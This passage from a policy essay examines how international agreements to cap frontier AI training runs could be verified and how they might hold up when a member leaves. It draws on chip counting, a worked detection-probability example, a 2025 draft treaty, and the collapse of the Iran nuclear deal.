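| On-site inspection | Yes, if governments consent | The inspected state | The inspectors go home |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes, with uncertain results | The inspected state for interviews, and a safe refuge for whistleblowers | Interviews stop, but people can still flee |
| Devices in or beside chips | Not yet against a determined state | Chip designers and the state where the chips are | The host can try to remove or bypass them |

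Chip counts can often survive a country's departure from an agreement. Every advanced AI chip needs a processor, high-bandwidth memory and special packaging, so a reliable count of any one of these gives a rough count of finished chips. If South Korea left, for example, inspectors in Taiwan could still count processors. This method would fail for a country that could make the whole chip at home, and China is the closest to being able to do so.

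Inspections are the most fragile form of verification, and a state can stop them without formally leaving the agreement. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, but remained a party until the treaty expired.

A partner that leaves the coalition still knows which sites the other members were watching and perhaps how. Intelligence agencies usually forbid recipients of a secret from passing it on without the owner's permission, so the remaining members may hold evidence from a former partner that they cannot show to anyone else.

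### A worked example

Suppose 40 data centres are large enough for a forbidden training run and the members of an agreement watch 30 of them. A country that picks one site at random for a secret run has a 75% chance of picking a watched one. If a member leaves and the others can watch only 20 sites, the chance falls to 50%.

If the run needs three different sites, it escapes only when all three are unwatched:

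10/40 × 9/39 × 8/38 ≈ 1.2%

The members therefore catch it about 99% of the time. With 20 sites watched, all three are unwatched in about 11.5% of cases, so they catch it about 88% of the time.

| | 30 of 40 sites watched | 20 of 40 sites watched |
|---|---|---|
| One site, watchers always notice | 75% | 50% |
| Three sites, watchers always notice | 99% | 88% |
| One site, watchers notice 80% of the time | 60% | 40% |
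| Three sites, watchers notice 80% of the time | 94% | 79% |
| Any number of sites, cheater knows which are unwatched | 0% | 0% |

The example assumes that the members know about all 40 sites, that the cheater chooses among them blindly, and that noticing one site is enough to expose the whole run. The second assumption is the weakest, because the ten sites that drop out of view are likely to be on the territory of the country that left, and a country that left in order to cheat would use those sites. The 50% figure is therefore more relevant to the remaining members, though even they might learn from the former member which sites are unmonitored. Spreading a run over several sites makes it easier to detect only if each site is still big enough to find, and a run split among dozens of small sites could go unnoticed.

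Suppose that a successful secret run would be worth $30 billion to a government, and that if caught it would gain nothing and pay a penalty. If the chance of detection is 75%, a penalty above $10 billion is enough to make cheating a bad bet. If the chance falls to 50%, the penalty has to be three times as large, above $30 billion. But the member that left the coalition will probably not join in sanctions, so the penalty is likely to shrink.

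### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be at a declared and monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger one and use them remotely.

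An Executive Council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could add others later. The council would decide by consensus, and either country could veto proposals from the technical body that kept the registers and coordinated inspections. This arrangement reflects who has the chips, but it leaves a gap. Any member could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the council would have to approve it by consensus, so China could block a visit to a Chinese site and the United States a visit to an American one. Baker and colleagues point out that states can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear matters. That gives a country some reason not to veto an inspection, but a veto would still keep inspectors from seeing what is in the building.

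Under the draft, the United States and China would each run their own verification effort and also receive everything the technical body collected. Members would promise not to hide sites from one another's satellites. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum, and contracts forbidding them to speak would be void. These provisions are the best part of the design because a government that distrusts the technical body can still reach its own conclusions.

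Countries outside the agreement would by default be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent monitored computing power in member states, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members might end that too. Taiwan could take part without signing, just as it already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If any country, member or not, seemed to be building superintelligence, any member could respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks, and as a last resort military strikes. Members would agree not to retaliate against a strike that met the rules, but outsiders would have made no such commitment and might well fight back.

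The agreement could survive the loss of an ordinary member such as Brazil, which would lose its supply of new chips if it left. Losing the United States or China would almost certainly end the agreement. The council would have only one original member left, and the technical body would lose one of its two main funders. The former partner would also keep a register showing the location of every large group of chips worldwide. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody else did, the next competitor would need perhaps two years to catch up.

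### An inspectorate, a treaty and an allied project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; posted online July 2025) proposes a system that would allow advanced AI and try to make it safer. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check that members met them, first by reviewing published documents and perhaps later by inspecting data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to countries that failed the agency's checks. The United States and its allies would also build the most advanced models together and share the costs with companies, as several countries shared the cost of developing the F-35 fighter.

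Belfield thinks the agency would probably not include China, because the American and Chinese governments are hostile to each other, China objects to export controls, and the United States fears spying. The agency would then have good access to sites in allied countries but none to Chinese sites, so its members would depend on intelligence to monitor those. His system could not reassure the United States that China was holding back, which is the main purpose of the 2025 draft. But a quarrel with China would not break the system, because it would never have relied on Chinese consent.

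A coalition controlling AI chips would be more vulnerable to its own members than one controlling nuclear goods. Many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, whereas the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Chips are therefore easier to control, since few countries have to agree, but each country matters more. If the Netherlands decided to sell its best chipmaking machines to anyone who could pay, no other member could take its place.

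An American departure would be worse. Belfield suggests that the allies could start their own project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap power from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers this a second-best option, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection. The inspection agency could continue after the joint project ended, since it would have its own staff and rules, but it would be unable to inspect most of the world's largest data centres.

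Chips also lose their value quickly, which Belfield counts as an advantage because a country that broke the rules would soon fall behind without new chips. But the penalty would take a year or more to hurt, so a government that expected to gain a decisive lead within months might accept it.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The coalition behind the Iran nuclear deal broke up even though the verification worked. The deal is therefore a useful test of the view, common among supporters of AI agreements, that trust is the main obstacle and good verification would overcome it.

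In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme. For 15 years, it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of it. In return, the other governments lifted most of their nuclear sanctions. IAEA inspectors tracked the uranium from the mines onwards with cameras, seals and frequent visits. The IAEA reported regularly that Iran was keeping to the limits, apart from two small overruns in its stock of heavy water in 2016, which Iran corrected.

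Donald Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. He objected that important limits would expire, that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, and that Iran had lied about its past weapons work. More inspectors could not have resolved the first two objections, which concerned the deal's terms. The day after Trump's announcement, IAEA head Yukiya Amano confirmed that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments.

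The remaining members could not replace what Iran had lost. The United States threatened to punish foreign companies that traded with Iran, and large European firms left. Britain, France and Germany set up a special trading channel in 2019, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then exceeded them step by step, reaching 60% enrichment in April 2021. The inspectors reported each step, but Iran cut back their access in February 2021 and removed 27 of their cameras in June 2022. Three years later, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

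Verification still let other governments see that Washington had left the nuclear deal while Iran was complying, and it gave them a fairly accurate account of what Iran did next. The inspectors stayed for years after the American exit because they worked for an international agency. American and Chinese inspectors under the 2025 draft would probably have to go home within days of a break, which is a good reason to give some of the work to international staff from the start.

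The deal also showed the need for clear rules about former members. It included a procedure called snapback that allowed any participant to restore UN sanctions without facing a veto. The United States tried to use it in August 2020, more than two years after leaving. Most Security Council members said it had no right to do so because it was no longer a participant. Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed, used snapback successfully in 2025.

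### Evidence from several sources

The simplest remedy is to use more than one kind of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe their six methods as largely independent, so that one can catch what another misses. They are independent in a technical sense, but several need access to the same building. Suppose chip logs, cable taps and power sensors would each catch a violation half the time, and foreign intelligence 40% of the time. Together they would catch about 92% of violations. If the host government expelled the inspectors and disconnected their equipment, all three technical methods would fail, leaving only foreign intelligence and its 40% detection rate.

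A coalition would do better to combine verification methods that different governments control. Satellites, intelligence and asylum for whistleblowers do not need the inspected state's permission, so they would still work after a realignment. To survive one, the coalition would have to keep paying for these methods even when successful inspections made them look like a waste of money.

### Notice periods

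A notice period gives the other members time to react before a departing member is free of its obligations. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares the exit terms of earlier treaties and recommends four months for an agreement among the NATO countries and China. His concern is that an outsider could suddenly obtain enough chips to compete. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so he argues that members should be able to leave in that time to avoid falling behind. Scher and colleagues propose twelve months because they worry more about what the departing member will do.

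A short notice period for withdrawal would let members respond if an outsider caught up, but it would also make it easier for the United States or China to leave after a quarrel. The second risk seems more serious while those two countries own most of the chips. If an outsider did catch up, the members could agree to raise the limit together.

Notice periods for leaving arms treaties have had mixed results. Japan gave two years' notice before leaving the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of battle fleets, so the other powers had time to plan new ships. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and claimed in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many governments still do not accept that it left lawfully. The United States gave the required six months' notice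 before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but Russia could do little in that time beyond objecting.

For AI, notice of withdrawal alone would achieve even less. By the 2025 draft's calculations, 100,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about three hours. A run a hundred times larger would take about 12 days. A country that kept its data centres until its last day as a member could break the limit within hours of leaving, before the others had agreed on a response.

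### Rules for members who leave

Scher and colleagues want a departing state to remove its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable, during its year of notice. They acknowledge that this goes further than earlier withdrawal clauses. A country like Portugal might comply to avoid sanctions. But the United States or China would be leaving in order to use those chips, and nobody could force either country to give them up without risking a war.

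Arrangements made before anyone wants to leave have a better chance:

- Chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep running, so that the others could let a departing member's licences lapse. The devices would have to withstand an owner with unlimited time to take them apart, and existing chips do not have them.
- The United States and China could install switches that let each disable the other's data centres. This would make leaving very expensive, but it would also give a hostile government, or a hacker, a way to shut down a country's AI services.
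- Members could put their largest data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left. The host would then have great power over both sides, and would need protection from both.

None of these is likely soon, since each requires a great power to give a rival control over something it considers vital. A fixed term is easier to accept. Finke recommends five years, with a possible two-year extension. During the five years, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Companies might spend the last year preparing to race, so inspectors would have to be most alert just before the deadline. But a government that disliked the agreement could wait for it to end instead of breaking it. Leeds and Savun found that alliances with a fixed term more often end in renegotiation, which gives some reason to think many governments would wait.

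The agreement could also set rules in advance for members that leave. A departing member should lose its vote, its access to new information and any right to trigger penalties on the day it leaves, and inspectors should keep their access until then. It could be allowed to return on the old terms within a set period, as the United States did with the Paris climate agreement in 2021. An easy return might tempt governments to leave for a few months, run a forbidden project and come back, so a returning member would have to let inspectors examine its data centres and training records for the time it was away.
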